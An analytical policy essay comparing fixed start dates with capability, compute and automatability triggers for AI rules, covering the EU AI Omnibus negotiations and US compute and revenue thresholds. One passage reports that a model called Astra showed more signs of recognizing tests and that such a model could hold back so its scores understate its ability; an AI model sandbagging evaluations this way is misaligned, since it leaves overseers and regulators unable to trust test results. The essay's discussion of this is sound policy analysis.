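Even on checkable tasks, multiplying task length by the same factor can raise difficulty by different amounts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. If lawmakers set two lines at 5 and 25 minutes, expecting a long gap between them, models could cross both almost at once.

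Individual models also depart from the trend. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was about seven months ahead of trend in its ability to exploit software flaws. The practical gain in finding such flaws was less clear. If a developer had timed a 12-month compliance program to finish on the date the trend implied, it would have been five months into the work when the model crossed the capability line. Holding the model back for the remaining seven months would have cost $70 million, at the $10 million a month assumed in the earlier worked example.

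### How developers apply their own thresholds

Several developers have already set their own capability triggers in safety frameworks, which list levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that each level requires. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model met its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model met this threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

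A developer that follows this practice only has to predict when its tests will no longer be able to show that a model is safe, which is easier than predicting when a model will become dangerous. The tests reach that limit before the model becomes dangerous, and the developer can see the limit approaching as scores on its easier tests near the maximum. The drawback is that the developer may apply expensive safeguards to a model that doesn't need them.

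In November 2026 OpenAI applied its own framework to the two GPT-6.2 models, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its findings. Both models met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. The two were released together, but only Astra met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns how much a model can contribute to AI research.

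OpenAI also found that Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than its predecessor did. Such a model may behave differently in a test than in use, and if it holds back, its score will understate its ability. Testing more often would not reveal this, since the model could hold back every time.

Anthropic's case shows how much doubt can remain even after a long investigation. METR spent from 12 August to 29 October 2026 inside the company, with access to unreleased results and staff interviews, to measure how much AI was speeding up its research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own index of test scores, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It gives METR's overall judgment as a factor of about two, plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to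 3. A legal line at "twice the earlier pace" would fall near the middle of both ranges. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot resolve the doubt.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold of "dramatic acceleration". People can agree on a measurement and still disagree about whether it crosses a threshold worded that way, which is one source of the constitutional complaint that capability tests are too vague. Forecasters had not expected the result either. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

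### When a range of dates is enough

A company can often plan without knowing exactly when its model will cross a capability line. Suppose the company in the worked example forecasts that its model will cross in 3 to 15 months. Because its program takes 12 months, the best time to start is now or very soon wherever in that range the crossing falls. An exact date would help with the budget but hardly change when the company starts.

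Under a fixed line, developers well behind the leaders get a warning that the leaders don't, because they can watch the leaders cross first. If a company is usually nine months behind, the leaders' results give it roughly nine months' warning, though it may never cross the line at all.

Lawmakers can make measurement errors matter less by setting the line below the level that worries them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds with margins of safety and argues for "good, not perfect" ones. With a margin, a model that tests below the line by luck is probably still short of the dangerous level. The drawback is that the duties also apply to some harmless models, which is also the main complaint about fixed dates.

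A law could remove much more of the uncertainty by naming one test and fixing its tasks, setup, spending limit, number of runs, scoring and pass mark. Developers could then run that test on a half-trained model and know roughly how close it was to the pass mark before any regulator did. On ARC-AGI-3, a rule specifying the standard setup and the average of six runs would have left little to dispute except the results of models within a point or two of the line.

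However, such a test is narrow, and developers can train for it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that just 14 tasks had shaped much of the discussion of AI progress in 2025. Their topics were public, so a developer could improve its result on them, perhaps unintentionally. Keeping tasks secret helps only for a while. ARC Prize keeps its main test games private, but has to send them to developers' systems to run the tests, and acknowledges that some may leak. It therefore plans to release a new version roughly once a year.

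A test named in a statute also goes out of date. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.50% to 100% in eight months, and METR's enlarged task collection was "nearly saturated" within weeks of its release. Legislatures rarely amend statutes that quickly, but they could let an agency replace the tasks on a published schedule and keep the rest of the procedure the same. Developers would then have to forecast how their models will do on tasks nobody has written yet, although they would at least know when new tasks would arrive and how the agency would score them.

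## What do fixed dates cost developers whose models pose little risk?

With a fixed date, companies don't have to forecast when a model will cross a capability threshold, but the rules also bind developers whose models pose little risk. The argument for capability triggers begins with the cost to those developers.

In 2024, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, proposed an alternative to fixed dates, in which policies take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Requirements would tighten quickly if AI advanced quickly, and relax if progress slowed. Holden Karnofsky described a similar approach that year in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. If a model has a given dangerous capability, such as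 being able to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must have given safeguards in place, and must delay the model if they are not ready. A developer whose models cannot do that would not have to pay for safeguards against it.

Bengio and colleagues worried more about laws coming too late than about companies paying too much, but rules that start at a capability level limit both problems. People who doubt that dangerous models are coming soon can still accept such a rule, because it costs companies little if they are right.

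In the earlier worked example, the company had a 30% chance of never crossing the capability threshold, and a trigger with a year's notice cost it an expected $6 million less than a fixed date. For a developer far behind the leaders, with a 95% chance of never crossing, the expected saving would be $19 million. The cost argument for triggers applies mainly to developers this far behind, and it depends on whether a law with a fixed date would cover them.

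### What the European estimates cover

The most detailed cost figures come from the European Union's high-risk rules. These apply to systems that the AI Act classes by use, such as software that assesses students, not to frontier models. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost a company at most about €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) explains that the €10,000 assumes a company that already follows standard business procedures. The Commission expected the rules to cover 5% to 15% of AI applications.

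Other figures from the same period were much higher. According to DataGuidance, a study supporting the proposal estimated that compliance would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it. Tech Monitor quoted the Commission's study as estimating that setting up a quality management system and assessing one product would cost €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year afterward. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned small firms to expect costs of up to €400,000, about the top of that range plus one year's upkeep. CEPS (2021), a Brussels research institute, called that figure too high. Defenders of the Act replied that few companies would pay that much, because most makers of regulated products already have a quality system.

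The estimates differ so much largely because they describe different companies. A medical equipment maker can add AI paperwork to a compliance system it already runs, while a start-up has to build one, and a fixed date gives both the same deadline.

By November 2025 the Commission was less sure of its original figure. Its staff wrote that no reliable calculation existed, because most of the Act did not yet apply, and that costs would rise significantly if companies had no technical standards to follow. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), summarizes this as an acknowledgment that several original estimates could be too low. The Commission expected companies to save €68 million to €204 million a year if the high-risk rules were delayed until the standards were ready.

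The Commission calculated that range by multiplying two figures. The first was its 2021 cost estimate for all providers of high-risk systems together, which was €100 million to €500 million a year plus about €100 million for verification. The second was 34%, the average extra cost of complying without standards, based on answers from companies that had volunteered to comply early.

The 34% rests on very few answers. Only 44 companies responded to the survey, they could skip sections, and the percentages for this question are consistent with 15 or 30 respondents. Two-fifths of those respondents gave no figure. The average is 34% only if they count as expecting no increase and every answer of "over 80%" counts as exactly 80%. Leaving out the companies that gave no figure raises the average to about 57% and the savings to between €113 million and €340 million.

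Either way, the sum measures the cost of a deadline that falls before the standards are ready, not what developers of harmless systems pay because a fixed date applies regardless of risk. It also leaves out general-purpose models, although their developers have no harmonised standards either. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

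A smaller duty in the same Act illustrates the complaint better. From 2 February 2025, every company that supplied or used AI had to make sure that its staff understood the technology well enough, whatever the risk of its systems. In the Commission's survey, 54% of respondents reported extra costs because they could not tell what the duty required, even though they already trained their staff. The Commission assumed a cost of up to €1,000 for each of the roughly 223,000 firms with ten or more employees that use AI, or up to €222.75 million a year, which is more than the top of its range for the high-risk rules. The €1,000 is little more than a guess, but the total is large because the duty covers so many firms. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the duty and have governments encourage training instead.

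Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, is a larger example of a broad law with a single start date. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a working paper which found that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's Play Store to leave and cut the benefit consumers got from the app market by about the same proportion. Companies had two years to prepare, so the problem was probably the cost of the duties rather than a lack of time. Because the finding covers the law as a whole, it cannot show how many apps would have stayed if the duties had depended on the sensitivity of the data.

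### A threshold that more models cross every year

Under the AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models have transparency and copyright duties, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes, but only providers of models with "systemic risk" have substantial duties to manage risk. The Act identifies these models mainly by a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. Meeting the threshold is only evidence that a model is among the most advanced, and the developer may rebut it.

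This presumption was reasonable in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of that year, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. By February 2025, xAI had used 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, or 46 times the 10^25 threshold. A model trained today with just over 10^25 operations will not come close to matching the most advanced models, but the presumption still applies, and its developer has to spend time and legal fees rebutting it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* also argues that a capable model should not qualify unless it poses systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. If courts accept that reading, a developer of a capable but harmless model would have a second defense.

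The threshold can also miss models that worry people. ESM3, a protein-design model, took only about 10^24 operations to train. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it, partly because of the kind of input and output it handles.

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations has 33 entries, and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models belong on it. The newest entries are from mid-2025, so the total is certainly higher now. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative. Where it had to infer compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one check, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for a model that had used 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly placing it above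 the threshold. A developer knows its own figure, so this uncertainty mostly affects regulators and the public.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar forecast for 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53. The table shows the total number of models above each threshold.

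| Threshold | By | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations (Kumar and Manning) | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| 10^26 operations (Epoch AI) | Start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 10^26 operations (Epoch AI) | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning's low and high figures are the ends of a forecast range, while Epoch AI's come from a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario for investment in AI. Epoch AI counts only notable models with their own large training run, so a law that also covered modified versions would apply to more models.

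A threshold that stays the same while training runs grow comes to work almost like a date. Epoch AI's central scenario has the compute of the largest runs growing 4.6 times a year until 2030. If a smaller developer grows at the same rate, the day it reaches the threshold follows from simple arithmetic:

years to crossing = log(threshold ÷ current largest run) ÷ log(yearly growth)

A developer whose largest training run took 10^24 operations would reach 10^25 in about a year and a half, and one at 10^23 in about three years. The law in effect gives each developer a start date based on the size of its largest run, regardless of what its models can do or whether they are dangerous. A developer can avoid the threshold, unlike a fixed date, by keeping its training runs small, but its models may then be weaker than its competitors'.

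Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had asked for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission can change the number itself through a delegated act, which adjusts details of a law without passing a new one. It promised to brief member states on its plans in September 2025. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), drawing on an internal Commission note, listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update. He reported that tens more models would probably pass the threshold within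 months, and enforcement was due to begin in August.

Raising the threshold also has a drawback, because as algorithms improve, a higher threshold could exempt models more dangerous than those covered in 2023. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that having the power to update the threshold does not settle how experts should choose a new one.

Lawmakers could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning looked at a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, and forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the burden on the leading developers, but a company would have to guess how much compute its rivals will use. If the threshold rose on a published schedule, a company could look up the 2028 figure today, but legislators would have to guess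 the pace of progress.

### Waiting until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, propose a different kind of trigger. Much compliance work is office work, such as running tests, writing reports and following changes in the law, which AI systems are getting better at. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that some AI rules should begin only when AI can do most of this work cheaply, and call this an automatability trigger.

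*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* illustrates this with a hypothetical bill that bans exporting certain AI models without permission. The bill covers models that cost more than $10 million in compute to train and that substantially help an untrained person engineer a pathogen, for example by making success 50% more likely. Testing for this today takes human experts, whom a large company can afford but a small one may not be able to. The bill would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated tool can identify the covered models. The tool may wrongly include at most 1% of models and wrongly exclude at most 1%. It must also be available to every company on fair terms, cost at most $10,000 per model and produce a summary that a person can check.

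A rule with an automatability trigger would be easier to plan for than most conditional starts. One month is very short notice for a 12-month compliance program, but it may be enough to buy a $10,000 service. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that compute thresholds only ensure that the companies paying for compliance are rich, while an automatability trigger caps the cost for everyone. Anyone who builds the compliance tools would also have a guaranteed market.

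O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the main danger, which is that the rule will start too late if AI becomes able to help build pathogens before it can test for that ability cheaply. Some duties also can't be automated, such as guarding a data center or waiting six months before releasing a model. The law professor Paul Ohm has argued that AI will bring compliance costs close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect the costs that remain to be larger than he does.

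The 1% limit in the example may be the hardest part to meet. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, testers would have to run it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous and see no misses. That many probably don't exist, although testers might make some by modifying existing models. The clause's "reasonable discretion" could let the Secretary accept weaker evidence, but companies would then have to guess what evidence would be enough. Current tools are not close to meeting the limit, judging by METR's finding that none of its AI-designed evaluations were useful. Companies that don't want the rule also have a reason not to build or sell the tool that would trigger it.

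### Which developers would save money

A law burdens fewer companies than there are models above its threshold. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Much of a safety program, such as the framework and the security work, serves all of a company's models. If a law covers only these developers, its start date costs nothing to the many companies that train small models or build products on other companies' models. The European duty to train staff was expensive because it had no such limit.

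Compliance is also cheap for the leading developers compared with training. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, the hypothetical $20 million program costs as much as four and a half hours of that spending. Holding back a finished model would cost far more, but a company that knows the date early enough can avoid the delay.

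But for a company just above 10^25 operations, a $20 million program would cost nearly three times as much as renting the chips, which Heim and Koessler estimated at $7 million. As computing gets cheaper, the program will eventually also cost more than a run of 10^26 operations, which O'Keefe and Frazier priced at roughly $100 million in 2023. The complaint about cost is therefore weak for the leading companies and much stronger for companies that reach an aging threshold because computing has become cheaper. Raising the threshold would help those companies without requiring any test of capability.

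A trigger would also reduce the information available. The Commission could estimate the cost of missing standards only because some companies had started to comply before they had to. Consumer groups and some standards bodies warned it that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in early compliance. Epoch AI has to estimate the compute of most large models because their developers don't publish it, and a reporting duty with a fixed date would replace those estimates with real figures. Reports on harmless models are useful too, since regulators need to know what ordinary results look like to recognize unusual ones.

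A capability trigger also works only if someone tests the models that have not crossed it. Developers of low-risk models would therefore pay for some testing under either kind of rule. A trigger can spare them the more expensive requirements, such as stronger security against theft and limits on release. Heim and Koessler's two-step proposal would divide the costs this way, and its first step could start on a fixed date.

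## What happened when the European Union had to choose between a condition and a date?

Legislators seldom have to choose between a condition and a fixed date for starting the same duties. The European Union's legislators did in 2026, for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a condition. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote, must both agree to a proposal before it becomes law, and both wanted dates.

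### A start that depended on the Commission

Duties for the AI systems that the Act lists by use were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and duties for AI built into products such as medical devices a year later. The Act describes these duties broadly and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were writing the standards and had fallen behind.

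According to Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), the Commission's draft changes to its digital laws still left the AI Act's timetable as it was on 10 November 2025. Nine days later, the Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus on AI, usually called the AI Omnibus, with a new timetable. The affected duties would begin some months after the Commission decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. If the Commission decided too late or not at all, the duties would begin on backstop dates.

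| | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems the Act lists by use | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

Because of the backstops, the condition could only make the duties start earlier. For listed systems, a Commission decision would have changed the start date only if it came before 2 June 2027, six months ahead of the backstop. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, so a decision that same day would have started the duties in late January 2027. Companies would have known that the duties would start within a window of about ten months, and would have learned the exact day at most six months ahead.

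According to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said at the launch that the rules were delayed so that standards, specifications and guidelines would be in place before they applied. She also said that the Commission was not backing down from the rules.

Two days after the launch, SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that the uncertain timing could add complexity. The law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) noted that nobody knew when the standards would be ready or when the Commission would decide, and advised clients to keep working toward compliance.

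That advice follows from the length of the notice period. If a compliance program takes 12 months, as in the earlier worked example, a company that waited for the Commission's decision would have had six months' notice and finished six months late. To be sure of finishing by late January 2027, it would have had to start in January 2026, six months before the amending law existed. With a fixed date of 2 December 2027, it could start in December 2026.

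The condition was also loosely worded. The Commission did not define "adequate". It wrote that the measures "may include" standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts) and guidelines, so it could arguably have counted guidelines alone as enough. Since it writes the guidelines, it would have been judging whether its own work was ready.

The condition may not have covered what mattered most. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, noted that standards are voluntary, because a company can show compliance in other ways. The Act cannot work without national enforcement bodies, and many member states had been slow to set them up. Caroli considered the member states' delays an even bigger factor than the late standards. The Commission listed those delays among its reasons for the proposal, but did not include the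 national bodies among the measures that had to be ready.

The Commission published no impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares alternatives. It described the changes as technical and wrote that there were no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare. Within four months, the Council and Parliament were comparing two options without any estimate of how companies would behave under each. The Commission had calculated savings, but these came from having standards ready before the deadline, which either design could achieve.

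### Why governments wanted dates

The Council dropped the condition early. By 18 February 2026, when its presidency circulated a second compromise text, the Commission's backstop dates had become the start dates. The Council's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects written comments from 21 governments.

Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions "essential to provide legal certainty for all stakeholders". Estonia wanted deadlines that were "clear and fixed, rather than flexible". Sweden strongly supported the new dates, and Denmark welcomed "definitive deadlines".

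Germany gave the fullest reasons. It agreed with the Commission that companies needed the standards, but thought that a flexible start would add complexity and prolong the uncertainty. If the condition stayed, Germany wanted the law to state the criteria for deciding that the support measures were adequate. It also wanted member states to have a stronger say in the assessment, because their authorities supervise the high-risk systems.

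Germany preferred a fixed extension of 12 months for both groups of systems. For listed systems this meant 2 August 2027, four months before the backstop. Germany was willing to give up those four months for certainty, so its position is better evidence that certainty has value in itself than a request for a fixed date that is also the latest on offer. Such a request may only reflect a wish for more time.

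Austria wanted to keep the original date and postpone only the penalties. Until the penalties began, supervisors could have advised companies and ordered corrections. The AI Act had already delayed fines in this way for general-purpose models. This would have been gentler on companies that had no standards to follow and fairer to those that had prepared on time, but the Council did not adopt it.

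Several governments thought a date for companies was not enough unless the Commission had deadlines too. Denmark noted that the postponement seemed to give the Commission more time as well. The Commission had missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and Denmark wanted that guidance at least six months before the duties began. Estonia asked that the Commission provide the standards and guidelines early enough for companies to adjust before the new deadlines.

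They got part of what they asked for. The presidency moved the deadline for guidance on monitoring systems after sale from 2 December 2027 to 2 September 2027, according to its *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026). The guidance would then be due three months before the duties start instead of on the same day. In the final regulation, the legislators did not postpone the Commission's duty to issue the high-risk guidance. They also required the Commission to publish guidance for makers of regulated products by 1 August 2027, a year before those companies' duties begin.

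### Agreement in March, a law in July

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026. Five days later, Parliament's two responsible committees backed the changes by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, and chose fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who led the work for one of the committees, asked for "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules". The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March.

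By then both institutions wanted the same two dates, but companies waited another four months for them to become law. The dates were in the same bill as several disputed matters, including a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Negotiators had expected to finish in late April but disagreed over the list of regulated products, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. They reached a deal on 6 May. The member states' ambassadors confirmed it a week later (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, 2026). Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, and its position corresponds to the final act (European Parliament, 2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June.

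Finland had warned in February that adding new prohibitions would push adoption closer to August, and that companies needed to know well before then. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU published the regulation on 24 July and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old start date of 2 August 2026. The old date remained the legal deadline until then. The German Digital Magazin's *5 Fakten* (2026) reported in July that several compliance advisers were warning companies not to relax too soon.

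A company that trusted the politicians could have stopped preparing in March and saved some money, but the law as it stood still required companies to be ready for duties that almost everyone expected to disappear.

Recitals are the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law. Those in the Commission's proposal and in the final law describe the same problem, late standards and late national authorities, in nearly the same words. The Commission concluded that the start should depend on whether support measures were available. Parliament and the Council instead set the two dates, and added that the Commission should have the support measures in place "in due time", for legal certainty and to avoid further delays. This turned readiness from a condition for the companies' duties into a task for the Commission. Recitals explain a law but do not bind anyone, so the duties will begin on the new dates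 even if the standards are late again.

The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement of the final vote, presented the fixed timeline as a priority for both institutions.

### Why businesses disagreed

Industry groups disagreed about when the rules should start, according to Niestadt's summary of their positions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's European branch, CCIA Europe, whose members include large American technology companies, asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. SMEunited, which represents small and medium-sized businesses, wanted the start linked to harmonised standards and official guidance. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecom operators, wanted the duties to begin a year after the standards were in place. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other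 groups, also supported the link to standards.

SMEunited's stated reason was that small firms must be able to rely on standards and practical guidance before the rules apply. For a small firm, a standard works much like a set of instructions. Without one, the firm has to work out what a phrase such as "human oversight" requires or pay a consultant, and it may have only one product to spread the cost over. If the rules start on a fixed date before the standards are ready, the firm has a deadline for a task that nobody has yet described. In the Commission's consultation, small firms had asked for more tools, guidance and simpler compliance, not for changes to the law.

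A large technology company has lawyers and engineers who can interpret the Act without a standard, and it may have staff on the committees that write one. It is more likely to struggle with coordination. It sells many products in all 27 member states and sets release schedules long in advance, so a start that the Commission could announce at six months' notice would disrupt many plans at once. Telecom operators buy much of their technology from suppliers, who would have to adapt to the standards before the operators could. That may be why the operators asked for a full year.

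The Commission's proposal would not have given the small firms what they wanted either, because SMEunited was asking for a much stronger condition. Under the proposal, the duties would have started on the backstop dates even if no standard existed, and before then the Commission might have accepted guidelines in place of standards.

CCIA Europe asked for the backstop dates, which were the latest start that the Commission's proposal allowed. Those dates offered both certainty and the longest possible delay, so the request does not show how much delay its members would have given up for certainty. All of these business groups wanted the duties to start later than August 2026. Consumer and civil society groups opposed a delay in any form.

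### Planning to arrive before the date

A company can also use a known date to avoid a rule. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. In the final regulation, the legislators clarified that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling identical units afterward without new certification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

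Moving the date back by 16 months lets more systems qualify for this exemption. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quotes Caroli's example of hiring software, which "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if a company launches it before 2 December 2027 and does not substantially alter it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament, told Soares that companies had an incentive to launch the riskiest systems early because those carry the most obligations. Spain had proposed requiring every existing high-risk system to comply by 2 August 2030, but the legislators kept that deadline only for public authorities.

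The exemption's value depends on what counts as a significant change. Developers update AI software often, so a company that freezes its hiring tool in 2027 to stay exempt will soon have an outdated product. The exemption could be very valuable for systems inside machines that stay in production unchanged for a decade.

A conditional start would have reduced this problem a little, because companies would have had six months instead of sixteen to rush a product out. A capability trigger that applies to every model above the threshold, including those already in use, would remove it.

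### Does the lesson carry over to capability triggers?

The legislature compared a condition with a date and chose the date for predictability. Opponents of capability triggers can cite that choice, but the condition concerned whether the rules were workable, not what any AI system could do. Standards also become ready for all companies on the same day, and an individual company can do little except watch for it. By contrast, a single company's model crosses a capability threshold at a time that depends partly on that company's own decisions.

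Germany objected that nobody had stated the criteria and that the Commission alone would decide. Both objections also apply to a capability rule under which duties begin when an official finds that a model is dangerous, if the law doesn't say how the official will measure danger. They apply much less to a law that sets a published test and a pass mark.

The same regulation left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged, including the compute threshold and the Commission's power to designate models. So a single EU act now has fixed dates for high-risk systems and triggers for frontier models. The Commission had not proposed changing the triggers, so keeping them was not an endorsement by the legislators, but the desire for predictability did not lead anyone to replace them with dates either.

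The episode also shows that a fixed date is certain only as long as the legislature keeps it. The Commission's condition would have left companies unsure of the start by about ten months. The fixed date, for which they had been preparing since 2024, moved by sixteen months, and the law that moved it took effect less than a week before the deadline. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objected that the Commission had reopened the Act before some of its most important safeguards had begun to apply. The legislature could also have changed the backstops in the Commission's plan, so a condition would have added to this uncertainty rather than replaced it.

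A condition might have served companies better if the legislators had put it in the original Act, because it would have adjusted to a delay without new legislation. Suppose the 2024 text had said that the duties would start six months after an official confirmed that the standards were ready, and no earlier than 2 August 2026. By early February 2026, companies would have known for certain that the duties would not start in August, because no official had confirmed that the standards were ready. Under the fixed date, they had to wait for an amendment, which took more than eight months from proposal to law.

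Such a condition would still need a backstop date, because experts from the regulated companies sit on standards committees, and a company that wants the duties to start later would benefit if those committees worked slowly.

### The standards are still unfinished

The new dates help companies only if the missing standards arrive in time. CEN and CENELEC were still working on them in September 2026, according to *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) by the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo. She argues that the Act's problems lie mostly in its content, that postponement solves none of them, and that the Omnibus "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". Companies that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new date comes.

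Raposo doubts that the standards will be much use even when they exist, because the same ones are meant to apply in fields as different as healthcare and policing, and a standard that works for one may be nearly meaningless for another. She also notes a shortage of notified bodies, the outside organizations that check some high-risk products before sale. More time could ease that shortage by letting these bodies hire and apply for approval, but it will not make a general standard more specific. She thinks uncertain rules favor companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with them, which fits the small firms' preference for waiting until the standards were ready.

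Her objection to the compute threshold for general-purpose models is less convincing. She says only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it, but the threshold is aimed at those developers, and a company far below it does not need a precise figure.

Raposo's criticism applies to the condition as well as the dates. Under the Commission's plan, the duties for listed systems would also have started by 2 December 2027, with or without standards. Only the stronger link SMEunited wanted would have protected small firms from that, but it would have left the public without the safeguards until the standards bodies finished.

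A company whose program takes 12 months had to start by 2 December 2026 to be ready for the new date. The Commission is preparing a "digital fitness check", a wider review of how the EU's digital rules work together. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the review in the first quarter of 2027, as the second step in simplifying those rules. A company that starts on time will therefore be a few months into its program when it learns whether the Commission wants to change the rules again.

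## Why did American laws settle on computing power and revenue?

California's legislators put a capability test into an AI safety bill in 2024 and took it out a few months later. The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have since passed instead cover developers that train very large models, and they put the heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. A company can work out its own compute and revenue without testing a model, but neither figure shows what the model can do.

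### The clause California dropped

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of "covered models" to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size on commonly used benchmarks. Developers who could show in advance that a model was safe would have been exempt.

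This performance clause was a capability trigger based on a forecast rather than a test result. Legislators wanted it so the bill would keep covering capable models as training became more efficient. They fixed the level at 2024 performance, so unlike the AI Act's relative test, the level would not have risen each time a competitor released a better model.

The clause would have been hard to apply whether or not a court accepted its wording. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that 10^26 was meant to capture the generation after GPT-4, so in 2024 there were few, if any, models of that size to compare with. A developer would have had to estimate how such a model would have scored on benchmarks that the bill did not name. The compute threshold already covered models above 10^26, so the uncertainty affected smaller developers, who were least able to pay lawyers to resolve it.

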